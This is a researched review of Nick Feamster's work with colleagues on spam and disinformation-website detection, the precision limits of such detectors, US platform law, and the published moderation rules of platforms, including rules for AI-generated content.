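# Nick Feamster's research on misinformation, online content and platform moderation

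## From detecting spam to studying online content

Nick Feamster is a computer scientist at the University of Chicago. According to his web page, he applies network measurement and machine learning to the performance, security and privacy of networks. He earned his doctorate at MIT in 2005, spent nine years on the faculty at Georgia Tech and moved in 2015 to Princeton, where he directed the Center for Information Technology Policy, according to his profiles at Expertise Finder and the University of Chicago. Much of his work concerns broadband speed, the privacy of smart-home devices and state censorship. A smaller part, mainly five papers all written with colleagues, concerns false or misleading material online and what platforms do about it.

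| Year | Question | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Does the posting behavior of people who spread political propaganda on Twitter set them apart? | Tweets on political topics |
| 2020 | Can software recognize a disinformation website without reading its articles? | Domain registrations, security certificates and hosting records |
| 2024 | What rules do the largest platforms publish about their users' posts? | Policy text from 43 platforms |
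| 2025 | What do users of generative AI products go through when the product blocks them? | Product policies and users' own accounts |
| 2026 | What rules do platforms publish for AI-generated content? | Policy text |

Feamster came to the subject from research on spam. The 2012 and 2020 papers are about detecting bad actors, while the later ones are about rules and their effect on users.

### Traces in the network

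Early spam filters searched messages for telltale words, so spammers misspelled the words or hid them in pictures. In *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, Ramachandran and Feamster (2006) proposed looking at how the mail travels instead. Spammers can easily rewrite a message, but changing the internet provider, block of addresses or network of hijacked computers they send it from takes far more effort, so a filter based on those traits should be harder to evade.

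To study these traits, they registered a domain that had no real email users, so all the mail it received was spam. This "sinkhole" collected more than 10 million messages from August 2004 to the start of January 2006. For each message, the server logged the sender's IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet), the route back to that machine, signs of its operating system, and whether any of eight public blacklists of spamming addresses already listed it. They compared the results with about 700,000 legitimate messages from a large email provider.

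Individual addresses were a poor target for filtering. About 85% of them sent the sinkhole fewer than ten messages over the whole period, and even the most aggressive blacklist covered only about half of the spam. Networks were a more stable target. Two of them, one Korean and one Chinese, sent more than a tenth of all the spam, and twenty sent over a third. With a few exceptions, these were not the networks that sent the most legitimate mail. Broad ranges of addresses separated spam from legitimate mail much less well. Ramachandran and Feamster also documented a small group of spammers who briefly announced a route to a block of addresses, often a hijacked one, sent their mail and withdrew the route. Half of those addresses were on no blacklist. All of these findings come from one domain, and Ramachandran and Feamster warned that their figures might not hold for the internet as a whole.

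The 2006 paper described spammers but did not build a filter. Hao, Syed and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting Spammers with SNARE*, did, with Feamster among the authors. SNARE judges the sender of an email, in its lightest version from a single packet of data, before the mail server has accepted any message. It uses five clues at that stage:

- the distance between sender and recipient (90% of clearly legitimate messages traveled about 2,500 miles or less, against 28% of clear spam);
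- how crowded the neighboring addresses are with other email senders, since infected machines tend to cluster;
- the local hour, because office mail follows the working day and spam follows the hours when people leave their computers on;
- the network the sender belongs to;
- whether the sending machine has any of four standard service ports open (90% of spamming addresses had none, against 55% of legitimate ones).

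No single clue is good enough, so SNARE combines them with a learning method called RuleFit, which computes a score F(x) = a₀ + Σ aₘfₘ(x). Each fₘ is either one of the clues or a simple rule about several of them, such as "far away and no mail port open", and the weight aₘ comes from training on labeled mail. The team trained the system on three days of logs from the security company McAfee, tested it on the following day, and moved the window forward ten times.

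With the threshold set to catch 70% of spam, the single-packet version wrongly flagged 0.44% of legitimate mail. Adding message size and the number of recipients reduced that to 0.29%, and adding a day of sending history reduced it to 0.20%. The error rate was 5.2% for addresses the system had not seen before, which matters because it was built to handle such addresses. The labels came from McAfee's own scoring, and the test excluded borderline cases by keeping only messages that McAfee's system had scored as certain. Hao and colleagues proposed using SNARE as a first pass before other filters.

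*PREDATOR* (Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2016), which Feamster also co-authored, moved detection even earlier, to the moment someone buys a domain name. People who run scams or distribute malware lose domains to blacklists and need a steady supply of new ones, so they buy in bulk and pick names that differ by a letter or by word order. The study used five months of .com and .net registrations to test whether these habits could identify such buyers. The system caught 70% of the domains that later turned malicious, typically days or weeks before blacklists did, and wrongly flagged 0.35% of the others.

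How much an error rate of 0.35% matters depends on how rare the target is. In SNARE's data about 95% of the mail was spam, so almost everything it flagged was spam. Princeton University's *New tool detects malicious websites before they cause harm* (2016) put new domain registrations at more than 80,000 a day. If only one in a hundred were malicious, PREDATOR would catch 560 of the 800 malicious domains and also flag about 277 legitimate ones. Its precision, the share of flagged items that really belong to the flagged class, would be about 67%. That is good enough for deciding which buyers to check, but not for refusing them automatically. Feamster similarly suggested that registrars, the companies that sell domain names, could respond to a warning from PREDATOR by choosing to "at least wait and do more due diligence".

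Screening at registration spread, and by 2023 the registries for .eu, .nl and .uk were running their own machine-learning detectors, according to a presentation by the DNS Abuse Institute (2023). But attackers still register new names continually, which is the starting point of *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of why they favor certain registrars.

### Misinformation, disinformation and moderation

When he joined Chicago, Feamster described disinformation websites and social media as the modern version of spam and added that "the same tricks for detecting unwanted messages work" (UChicago CS, *Security, Online Speech, and A Better Web For All*). Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020) likewise credit earlier work on malware, phishing and scams for their approach in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*.

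One weakness of the analogy is that misinformation is harder to label than spam. Everything that reached the 2006 sinkhole was spam, because nobody there had asked for mail. But someone has to decide whether a news article is false or misleading, and people who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether those labels apply.

Misinformation, broadly, is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation usually implies intent. Hounsel and colleagues found that common definitions include an intent to deceive, to do harm or to get others to pass the material on. Their own working definition omits intent, which is hard to observe from outside. They define a disinformation website as one that looks like a news outlet covering politics or current events but departs significantly from the norms of professional journalism. A satirical site counts if readers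 cannot easily tell that it is satire. Authentic news sites may be openly partisan, provided they follow norms such as naming their authors and correcting their errors. The definition applies to whole sites and does not determine whether any particular article is true.

*Community Guidelines Make this the Best Party on the Internet* (Schaffner, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) defines content moderation as deciding whether to publish, remove or flag what third-party users post. Platforms also label posts and rank them lower in the feed, and makers of generative AI products moderate both users' requests and the system's output. The 2024 study groups misinformation with spam, fake products and false advertising as misleading content.

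### The American law behind platform rules

American platforms write their own rules for most kinds of content because the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what the government may forbid people to say but does not bind private companies. The amendment protects a good deal of false or hateful speech, so Congress could not simply outlaw most misinformation, though a platform can delete it.

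Section 230, a 1996 statute, protects a platform whether it leaves content up or removes it. Under the statute, no provider of an online service counts as "the publisher or speaker" of information supplied by someone else, so a person defamed in a post can sue whoever wrote it but generally not the site that carried it. A provider is also not liable for restricting, voluntarily and in good faith, material it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even where the Constitution protects that material. Exceptions to the immunity include federal criminal law, certain sex-trafficking claims and intellectual property.

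Schaffner and colleagues trace this arrangement to governments' fear that liability would lead platforms either to remove too much valuable speech or to stop moderating altogether. Without legal rules, platforms developed elaborate policies of their own.

Section 230's protection has become less certain. In the NetChoice cases, the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of content as the platform's own expression, which seemed to favor platforms. But Huddleston (2026) explains in *New Moderator's Dilemma* that a federal appeals court then reasoned, in a case against TikTok, that if the algorithm's choices are the company's own speech, Section 230 may not protect the company when someone sues over what the algorithm promoted. Huddleston expects generative AI to make the question even harder.

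Copyright works differently because Section 230 does not affect intellectual property law. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains that under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), platforms avoid monetary liability for their users' infringements if they promptly remove infringing material and meet certain other conditions. According to Authors Alliance (2020), a group that represents authors, the process starts when the copyright owner sends a takedown notice. The platform removes the material and tells the user who posted it. The user may send a counter-notice asking for its return, and the platform must then tell the owner that it will repost the material unless the owner sues within 14 days.

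Federal copyright law therefore gives a user accused of infringement a way to contest the decision, but Section 230 gives no equivalent to a user whose post a platform removes as misinformation. The 2024 study uses copyright as a comparison for this reason.

### Feamster on automated moderation

Feamster's first public argument against relying on filters was also about copyright. In 2017 some copyright holders wanted Congress to make filtering software a condition of the DMCA's protection. Evan Engstrom and Feamster opposed the plan in *The Limits of Filtering*, which examined how the common tools work and concluded that a mandate would endanger internet businesses while doing little to reduce infringement. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Filters Are Expensive and Far From Perfect* (2017) quotes their description of the tools as "costly, easily circumvented, and limited in scope". Engstrom worked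 for Engine, an advocacy group for startups, and startups would have had to pay for the filters, so the paper is partly advocacy. Still, it is right that even a tool that only compares uploads with a database of known works makes mistakes.

Feamster widened the argument the following year. On March 20, 2018, he spoke at a Berlin workshop on using AI to govern online communication, which the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society co-organized. The next day he wrote it up as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Online Content Moderation* on Freedom to Tinker, the blog of his Princeton center. He complained that because engineers in his field had learned to filter spam, regulators assumed platforms could filter hate speech or copyright violations just as easily. But checking a file against a database of known offending files is very different from judging the meaning of new content,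 which parody, irony and fair use make more difficult.

He also listed difficulties he had heard from other participants. Countries define unlawful speech differently, so each jurisdiction would need its own classifier. Language also changes, and groups sometimes reclaim slurs, which causes errors in keyword filters. According to the participants, most filters at the time relied on keywords. This last difficulty is less serious now because language models take context into account, which word lists could not, but a better model still cannot determine whether German or American law should apply to a post.

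The participants widely expected humans to stay involved, with software sorting the queue and helping reviewers work faster. Feamster agreed and called the division of labor between people and machines an unsolved technical, social and legal problem.

Feamster's 2018 warning does not necessarily contradict his later remark that the old tricks work. The warning concerns software that judges what a post means, while the tricks rely on where a site is hosted and how its owner set it up. The 2020 study tested whether those traces separate disinformation from news well enough to be useful.

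The part of the post most relevant to his later work concerns access to data rather than algorithms. Spam researchers could collect their own data, as he had done in 2004 by registering a domain and waiting for spam to arrive, but nobody outside the platforms could do the same for moderation because only the companies had the posts, the classifiers and the decisions. For example, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft shared a database of digital fingerprints of unwanted content. Outsiders could not audit it, and getting a wrongly listed item removed seemed nearly impossible. He was also troubled by organized campaigns of complaints against groups such as the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority from Myanmar, because platforms tended to remove content first and were slow to restore it.

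Feamster concluded that platforms now held the real power over speech and that researchers needed new ways to hold them to account. He suggested starting small, with tools that measure removals on one forum or topic, and pointed to Politwoops, a site that tracks tweets politicians have deleted. He also listed questions platforms should be able to answer, including how users learn that a post has been removed, why it was removed, and what they can do if the decision was wrong. The 2024 and 2025 studies addressed several of these questions using the material outsiders can get, which is the rules companies publish and the experiences users report.

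## Finding propagandists and disinformation websites by their traces

Feamster's first study of political content used tweets, which outsiders could collect in bulk. In *#bias*, Lumezanu, Feamster and Klein (2012) asked whether people who spread propaganda on Twitter behave differently from other users. As in the spam research, they looked at how messages traveled and ignored their content.

### Propagandists on Twitter

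The tweets were about the 2010 Senate race in Nevada and the 2011 debate over raising the federal debt ceiling. According to Georgia Tech's press release, *Four Telltale Signs of Propaganda on Twitter*, the team gathered nearly 100,000 tweets with the hashtags #nvsen and #debtceiling, about 80% of all tweets on the two topics in that period.

The paper defines propagandists as users who consistently express the same opinion or ideology. To find them, the team started from accounts with well-known politics, such as those of public figures. It then used existing algorithms to group users by whom they retweeted, assuming that people mostly retweet their own side. The team labeled users propagandists ("hyperadvocates" in the press release) if they retweeted mainly messages from their own group.

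These users sent many tweets in a short time, retweeted a lot while writing little of their own, retweeted very quickly, and posted identical or nearly identical messages at the same moment as other users with whom they had no visible connection. The Nevada race had fewer people tweeting but relatively more heavy tweeters, while advocacy in the debt-ceiling debate relied on widespread retweeting of people who posted little.

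The selection method partly explains why the propagandists retweeted a lot, since users had to retweet to qualify. Their speed and duplicate messages are more informative because the selection didn't require them. A larger problem is that the definition fits a retired voter who retweets one party all day as well as it fits a hired operative, and nobody established that any of these accounts was paid, fake or under someone's direction.

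Sincere activists also coordinate. The Atlantic's *It's Not Misinformation. It's Amplified Propaganda* describes an anonymous account that, in July 2020, told members of a chat server for fans of Senator Bernie Sanders how to get #PelosiMustGo onto Twitter's national trending list. It told them to start at noon Pacific time, retweet one another and use no more than two hashtags, so that Twitter would not mark them as spam. A detector built on the 2012 habits would probably catch the burst and the fast retweeting. It might not find duplicate tweets, since the organizer asked people to write their own.

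The four habits are therefore evidence of organization, but other evidence is needed to tell whether that organization is deceptive. Feamster's warning in the press release that what looks like many independent sources "can be part of an orchestrated campaign" fits this narrower reading. Lumezanu and colleagues were also careful, writing that the features "appear to distinguish" propagandists from more neutral users and offering them as a starting point for detection.

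### A detector for disinformation websites

Eight years later Feamster and five Princeton colleagues, including Hounsel, tried a similar idea on websites. They reasoned that a fake news outlet can look real to readers but still differ from a real one in its domain registration, security certificate and hosting, which they called infrastructure features. Some of these features exist before the site publishes anything, so a detector that uses them could work earlier than one that analyzes articles.

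The team first collected examples by merging lists of disinformation websites from fact-checkers, news organizations and researchers, then checked each site against their own definition. The definition includes some satire, partly because disinformation websites increasingly claim in small print to be satirical, but the team removed obvious satire and hyperpartisan outlets such as InfoWars and The Gateway Pundit. That left 769 sites, of which 582 had already gone offline or turned into something else. The team could reconstruct the features of 364 of those 582, starting from Internet Archive snapshots, which gave a final set of 551 sites.

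For comparison, they collected 553 authentic news websites, about half of them local papers, broadcasters and magazines. They also collected 555 other sites from links on Twitter, excluding any that a commercial service classified as news or politics.

They then described each site with 33 features. Some examples:

- whether the domain name contains a word such as "herald" or "tribune" (the most useful feature of all);
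- how long the domain name is, and how long the domain has existed;
- which company registered it, and whether the owner used a service that hides their identity;
- whether the site's certificate, which lets browsers encrypt the connection, has expired;
- which WordPress theme the site uses.

The classifier was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to a site's features and produces a probability for each class. The forest averages these probabilities and picks the class with the highest average. Hosting features alone did moderately well and certificate features did poorly. Registration features did well enough that the researchers thought registrars could plausibly act on them.

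The full classifier reached a ROC AUC of 0.95 for the disinformation class, a strong result for a method that doesn't analyze articles. This means that it gives a randomly chosen disinformation website a higher score than a randomly chosen site of another kind 95% of the time.

### Why precision collapsed on the live web

In February 2019 the team ran the system for five days on live data. It took in 1,326,151 sites from newly registered domains with news-like names, newly issued certificates, and links posted on Twitter and Reddit. The team then randomly sampled 100 sites from each predicted class, using only sites from Twitter, and labeled them by hand.

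Precision on the disinformation class was 0.05, so only about one flagged site in twenty was disinformation. A longer draft of the paper, *Supporting Early and Scalable Discovery of Disinformation Websites* (2020), gives 0.09. The difference matters little, because five hits in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true precision of roughly 2% to 11%. The reviewers did find two disinformation websites that nobody had publicly reported, both with plainly false claims and misleading headlines.

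A classifier with an AUC of 0.95 can still be wrong about nineteen of every twenty websites it flags, largely because disinformation websites are rare. As in the PREDATOR example, a low base rate reduces precision but does not affect AUC. The table uses invented figures for a detector that catches 90% of disinformation websites and wrongly flags 2% of all others. The first row applies it to a collection the size of the team's, and the second to a million sites, of which 1,000 are disinformation.

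| Illustrative case | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 551 disinformation websites among 1,659 | 496 | 22 | about 96% |
| 1,000 disinformation websites among 1,000,000 | 900 | 19,980 | about 4% |

In the second case, at least half of the detector's flags would be correct only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 0.09% of innocent sites, roughly a quarter of PREDATOR's error rate.

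Hounsel and colleagues gave other reasons. Their training data was aging, and only about a third of the disinformation websites in it were still live, while all the news sites were. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to tell dead sites from live ones. Domain lifespan, one of its most predictive features, looks especially vulnerable to this problem. The draft adds that researchers often find disinformation websites through what they have in common, such as a shared owner, so a classifier can learn features of a few networks that are little help in detecting others.

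The "other" group may also have caused problems. The team left political sites out of it, so the classifier's training data included no honest political blogs or campaign pages, and Twitter users often link to both.

Hounsel and colleagues point out that a detector by Chen and Freire, which did analyze articles, also performed much worse in a live trial than on curated historical data, where its AUC was 0.97. They criticize earlier studies for training and testing on articles from the same websites, which inflates the results.

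### Human review and evasion

Because people would review the software's flags and make the decisions, the researchers considered even low precision good enough to validate the design. This argument is partly convincing, since someone who checks twenty sites and finds one worth acting on may be using their time well, especially if the alternative is waiting for users to complain.

But with all the features available, the pilot classified 136,550 sites as disinformation, according to the draft. That is about one site in ten, and more than 27,000 a day. At one minute per site, a platform would need about 57 people working eight-hour days to review them, and a minute is not long to decide whether an unfamiliar outlet follows journalistic norms. Because the system flagged a tenth of all sites, a flagged site could be at most about ten times as likely to be disinformation as one picked at random.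 A platform could raise the threshold for flagging or review only widely shared sites, and the draft's case for human review would be stronger with figures on how much disinformation each choice would miss.

Commercial practice supports the general design. NewsGuard (2026), a company that sells ratings of news sites, uses software from Pangram Labs to find outlets whose text appears to be mostly AI-generated, and its analysts then remove the false positives. NewsGuard reports finding 300 to 500 new sites a month, which a modest staff can handle. But because the system analyzes articles, it can't detect a site until the site has published some.

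Hounsel and colleagues also argued that evading detection is burdensome. They conceded that a site can easily change its WordPress theme or renew a certificate. But getting an older domain requires planning ahead or buying one, and a better detector could look for the change of ownership after a purchase. Dropping words like "news" from the name might make the site less credible to readers.

A recent case supports the point about age. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* describes Alaska Navigator, one of at least six "local news" sites that the political group One Nation runs in states with important Senate races. The site carries an article dated January 2026, but its domain dates from March 20, 2026. A publisher can easily backdate an article but doesn't control the registration record. The site's source code also contains the name of a tool for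 generating dummy content.

Hosting is a weaker obstacle because sites can change providers. *On the Infrastructure Providers That Support Misinformation Websites* (Han, Kumar and Durumeric, 2022) examined 440 misinformation and hate sites and found that when hosts or registrars dropped a major site, it nearly always came back with another provider. The new provider was often one known for ignoring what its customers publish, which might itself give a site away. Cloudflare is a bigger problem for detectors because it stands between a website and its visitors and can hide where the site is hosted. It served 34.3% of the misinformation sites and 19.6% of mainstream ones, so a site that uses it to hide its host can still look fairly ordinary.

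The argument that operators will struggle to evade detection is strongest when a campaign must start quickly. An operator can remove several of the best clues at moderate cost by buying domains a few years ahead, or buying old ones, and putting them behind Cloudflare.

### Acting before a site publishes

Hounsel and colleagues suggested that search engines could check sites as they crawl them, social networks could check links as users share them, and registrars could look into suspicious names. They gave the example of a domain that sounds like a local newspaper but has its infrastructure overseas. A reviewer might then discover that the town has no such paper. They also built a trial Chrome extension that puts a warning page in front of a suspected site, lists the three features that counted most against it, and lets the user continue anyway. If such a tool relied on unreviewed flags with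 5% precision, nineteen of every twenty sites it warned about would not be disinformation sites.

The authors warned that removing authentic news, satire or commentary, however partisan, "risks undermining free speech". The danger is greatest at registration, because the site has no articles yet for a reviewer to judge or for the owner to cite in their defense. Someone starting an honest local paper, like many people setting up a fake one, registers a new domain, probably puts "news" or "herald" in its name, and may hide their home address behind a privacy service.

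The pilot classed about 183,000 domains as disinformation using registration features alone, but only about 137,000 once every feature was available. That difference is a good reason for a registrar not to refuse a name because it was flagged at registration. The authors expected that in most cases the system would keep probing a flagged domain and classify it again when content appeared, which is a more defensible use of an early flag.

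Some websites are hard to judge even after seeing their content. Alaska Navigator discloses its ownership in small, faint type at the bottom of the page. It may well meet the 2020 definition of a disinformation website, since it presents itself as a news outlet but is a political group's publication. It is also political speech by a domestic group in an election year, and few people want registrars to decide whether to take such speech down.

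### What later studies found

Later work complicates the analogy with cybercrime. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) finds that, among about 1.52 million domains, those created by attackers had a median age of 60 days when security tools first flagged them. In *CRED-1*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) compiled 2,672 domains with credibility problems, found a median age of 14 years, and concluded that domain age is not a strong sign of misinformation. Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns of malware and phishing, flagged only two of these domains.

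The apparent contradiction with the 2020 study, where lifespan was one of the best features, may come from differences between the two collections. Half the domains in *CRED-1* are outlets that mix factual reporting with biased or misleading content, and the list includes InfoWars and The Gateway Pundit, which Hounsel and colleagues had deliberately removed from theirs. The age figures in *CRED-1* also cover only domains with a current registration record, so many short-lived sites have dropped out. Age probably helps find throwaway imitation newspapers but does little to find established outlets with low standards. A blocklist built for phishing would miss nearly all sites of both kinds.

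Other researchers added content and links. Waissbluth, Farid and colleagues (2022), in *Domain-Level Detection and Disruption of Disinformation*, combined a site's visible text, its descriptions for search engines and its hyperlinks. Disinformation websites link heavily to one another, and a classifier using only three link-based ratios was 95.1% accurate. The combined classifier had an F1 score of 94.1%, a measure that balances precision against the share of disinformation sites caught. But nearly a third of the sites in this collection were disinformation, and the comparison group was popular websites of all kinds. Word stems such as "trump", "conserv" and "polit" were among the best predictors, which suggests that the classifier was partly separating political sites from shops and games. The researchers wanted search engines and social feeds to demote the worst offenders, which does less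 damage than removal when the classifier is wrong.

Traces may be most useful for connecting sites to one another. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) used an algorithm that infers relationships between websites from the stories they publish. One cluster contained 338 sites with harmless-sounding names such as southindynews.com. Registration records confirmed the connection by showing that all of them had used Epik, a registrar popular with misinformation and hate sites, though a single site's Epik registration would have been weak evidence.

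A site's sources of income are another trace, and a possible way to put pressure on it. Han and colleagues found ads on 62.7% of misinformation sites, against 34.9% of mainstream ones. Ads from one network, RevContent, appeared on 22.8% of the misinformation sites and almost nowhere else. They thought cutting off ad and payment income was more promising than cutting off hosting, though their evidence that sites then stop publishing is anecdotal.

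Advertising matters more now that AI has made articles almost free to produce. In April 2023 NewsGuard identified 49 news sites written mostly or entirely by AI, according to *The rise of AI-generated news websites* from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. By March 2026 NewsGuard had counted 3,006, including 358 that it linked to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that imitates local newspapers. Better detection explains some of the increase, since the first count relied on searching for phrases typical of chatbots. Ads from Expedia and AT&T ran beside a story, invented by one of these sites, that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship, although Coca-Cola was not a sponsor.

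When text is easy to produce, detectors that rely on clumsy writing work less well, and owners who lose a site can replace it with less effort. But every replacement still needs a domain and a host, so infrastructure may now be more useful for detection, relative to text, than it was in 2020.

AI-written text is a good reason to check an article, but it does not identify a fake outlet by itself, because real newspapers publish it too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found signs of AI in 4.56% of opinion pieces at three reputable newspapers between June and September 2025. In the paper's manual check of 200 newspaper articles, 41% of those that software had labeled AI-generated contained at least one invented claim, compared with 5% of those labeled human-written.

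A newer trace is robots.txt, the file in which a website tells automated crawlers what they may read. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among sites with this file, 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. This difference would not remain useful for detecting misinformation sites, since a site's operator can edit the file in a minute. A greater concern is that AI companies' crawlers face fewer restrictions on the unreliable sites.

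Some campaigns depend less on their own websites. Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) describes a network of more than 750 Facebook pages, apparently run from Vietnam, that spread AI-generated stories aimed at Belgian users, among others. Outsiders can examine the registrations of the network's linked websites, but Facebook holds the records of who runs the pages. Companies that run search engines and chatbots also affect what readers see. Shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reported on sites of unknown origin aimed at important House races. ChatGPT was drawing on these sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

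## What platforms' published rules say

When a detector correctly flags a website or post, a platform still has to decide what to do about it. Outsiders rarely see those decisions, but they can read the rules platforms publish. University of Chicago teams that included Feamster collected rules on copyright, harmful speech and misleading content in 2023, and rules on AI-generated content in 2025.

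### How the researchers collected the rules

Platforms spread their rules across terms of service, community guidelines, help centers, seller policies and company blogs. To gather them, Schaffner and colleagues built a scraper, a program that downloads web pages automatically. They gave it starting pages for each platform, found by hand and with search engines. The scraper followed links up to two steps from these pages and kept any page that contained a keyword for one of the three topics. The keywords for misleading content included "misinfo", "spam", "fake" and "trust". The software then extracted each sentence with a keyword, plus the five sentences on either side.

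For each platform, one coder read all the passages and labeled the purpose of each piece of text by hand, such as justifying a rule, giving an example of banned content, describing a penalty or explaining how to appeal. A second coder checked the result, and the team settled doubtful cases in meetings. Much of what the scraper kept was useless, because words like "copyright" and "trust" often appear in a page's header or footer. Of the 8,514 pages collected between May and July 2023, only 1,302 contained relevant rules.

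The pages came from all 43 mainly English-language sites with user-generated content on a list of the 200 most popular websites. The sites include Facebook, YouTube, Booking.com, four news organizations and five pornography sites. The coders marked 11,361 segments of text: 3,953 on copyright, 3,034 on harmful speech and 4,374 on misleading content.

The study's percentages are mostly shares of these segments, not of platforms. If 10% of the text on a topic concerns appeals, the share of platforms that allow appeals could be higher or lower. A company with a large help center also affects these percentages more than one with a single page of rules.

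### Misleading content compared with copyright

Of the text in which platforms cited a legal requirement as their reason for moderating, 73.5% concerned copyright and only 12.7% concerned misleading content. This is what one would expect under U.S. law, which sets out a takedown procedure for copyright but, through Section 230, lets platforms decide how to handle misinformation. Platforms mostly justify moderating misleading content by appealing to safety, trust or their community's values.

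| Share of the text within each topic | Copyright | Harmful speech | Misleading content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for moderating that cite community, trust or safety | 21.3% | 83.2% | 82.0% |
| Moderation criteria that are definitions and not examples | 7.5% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Safeguards that give users an active role | 83.3% | 61.5% | 51.0% |
| All text that concerns appeals | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

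Platforms rarely define misleading content. Facebook said it could list the kinds of hate speech it banned but not the kinds of misinformation, because what is true one minute may not be true the next. It defined misinformation as a claim that "an authoritative third party" had determined to be false, which gave users some idea of who made that decision but no explanation of how they made it.

The 2.3% figure is low partly because of the coding method. The text often mixed definitions with examples, and the coders usually marked such passages as examples unless they contained a phrase like "we define". They applied the same rule to all three topics, so the difference between topics is more reliable than the figure itself.

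About half of the text on safeguards against misleading content gives users a role, such as reporting posts. The share is higher for copyright because the law relies on owners to send notices. Platforms also handle the two kinds of report differently. GitHub, a site for sharing software code, said it did not judge copyright claims and checked little more than whether a notice met the legal requirements. For misleading content, a platform has to investigate the post itself. Misleading content accounted for 42.1% of all the text about investigations, compared with 14.9% for copyright. Heavy use of reports also exposes platforms to the organized complaint campaigns that worried Feamster in 2018.

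Users who want to read the rules before posting may have trouble finding them. Thirty-four of the 43 platforms had community guidelines, but only 12 of those linked to them from the landing page. Help centers were easier to reach, but users still had to search for the right terms there.

### How much platforms explain about appeals

Copyright accounted for 75.3% of the text about appeals (roughly 320 passages), misleading content for 15.3% (roughly 65) and harmful speech for 9.4% (roughly 40). The coders marked more segments on misleading content than on copyright overall, so the volume of copyright text does not explain the gap.

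Schaffner and colleagues conclude that users can do little about a moderation decision unless it concerns copyright. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that platforms explain little, which still matters because an appeal is of little use to users who don't know about it. A single page on how to appeal any removal would help users with all three topics but add only a passage or two to the count, and the scraper would miss the page if it contained none of the keywords. Counting the platforms that offer an appeal for each topic would test the conclusion more directly.

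Seventeen of the 43 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and Pornhub, had at least some text on every element the team considered essential, from reasons and definitions to penalties and appeals. None of the four news organizations did. This result depends heavily on the coders' strict rule about definitions, because 22 of the 26 incomplete platforms had no definitions at all.

The authors recommended that platforms and regulators agree on standard places and formats for moderation rules, possibly including a machine-readable format. This would let a regulator compare many platforms without repeating months of scraping and coding. But standardization would not make vague rules clearer, and the authors acknowledged that platforms may resist giving details that help people evade detection.

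### Rules for AI-generated content

In *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), Gao, Ahmed and colleagues ran the same scraper on 40 popular social media platforms, half of them from the earlier study. The new keywords included "ai", "deepfake" and "synthetic". Between April and June 2025 the team collected 2,518 pages, of which 361 were relevant.

Gao and colleagues found that 27 of the 40 platforms they studied had explicit rules for AI-generated content. The other 13 had general rules that covered it. The researchers sorted the 27 platforms' rules into six approaches, and most platforms used more than one.

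| Approach | Platforms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Applying existing rules | 25 | SoundCloud's ban on impersonation mentions artificial intelligence |
| Disclosure and labels | 18 | YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic synthetic media |
| Special restrictions on posting and sharing | 5 | Stack Overflow bans AI-generated answers |
| Limits on earning money | 6 | Medium keeps AI-generated writing out of its paid program |
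| Controls on built-in AI tools | 14 | TikTok labels stories made with its AI Alive tool |
| User education and controls | 17 | Pixiv lets users hide AI-generated work in search results |

Under the most common approach, using AI to write a false post makes little difference to whether it breaks the platform's rules.

AI disclosure rules vary because platforms have different reasons for them. Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube mainly wanted to keep viewers from mistaking synthetic media for real events, so their rules focused on realistic content. DeviantArt, Medium and Pixiv, which host creative work, wanted to distinguish human authors from machines. An obviously artificial cartoon made almost entirely with AI would therefore need a label on Pixiv but not on YouTube. Only nine platforms defined AI-generated content. TikTok's definition included anything modified by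 AI, while Pixiv's included only work made entirely or mostly with AI.

Thirteen platforms also added labels themselves. Most of those that explained how looked for marks that AI tools attach to a file, and five also used software that tries to detect AI use from the content itself. Both methods make mistakes, but only Pinterest and Vimeo let users appeal an AI label on human-made work. TikTok told users they could not remove an automatic label.

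Most of the special restrictions were on sites for creative work or shared knowledge. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, reasoned that anyone who wanted a chatbot's answer could have asked a chatbot. Yelp banned AI-written reviews. Medium allowed fully AI-generated articles but did not recommend them to a wide audience. Medium, Pixiv and Reddit barred users from earning money from AI-generated content. Medium also said that users removed from its paid program for breaking this rule could not appeal.

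Seventeen platforms had their own AI tools, and 14 of them described controls on what the tools produce, similar to those of the standalone products in the 2025 study. Seventeen platforms offered users some help with AI-generated content, such as labels or advice on spotting scams, but only four let users choose to see less of it. Only Medium, Patreon, Stack Overflow and TikTok had a dedicated policy page, so users of the other platforms had to piece the rules together from several places.

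### What Gao and colleagues recommended

The authors asked platforms to publish such a page, to tell users why a post received an AI label, and to let them contest the label. The case for appeals is strong because the detectors are unreliable and almost no platform let users appeal.

They also proposed graded disclosure. Creators increasingly use AI for one part of a work, so a single "AI-generated" label can mislead. Spotify's policy, for example, treats vocals, instrumentals and post-production separately. But platforms struggle to tell whether AI was involved at all, so finer labels would depend on creators' honesty. Poor detection also limits the proposal to give users more control over AI-generated content in their feeds, since a filter can hide only the posts that a platform has identified.

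The authors recommended that regulators update the law on ownership, authorship, liability and commercial use of AI-generated content. They thought unclear copyright law was probably why so few platforms had rules on ownership. This is plausible, but the study collected web pages and did not ask the companies for their reasons. The authors also wanted official guidelines that would require platforms to have explicit AI policies and specify protections for users, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for moderation more generally.

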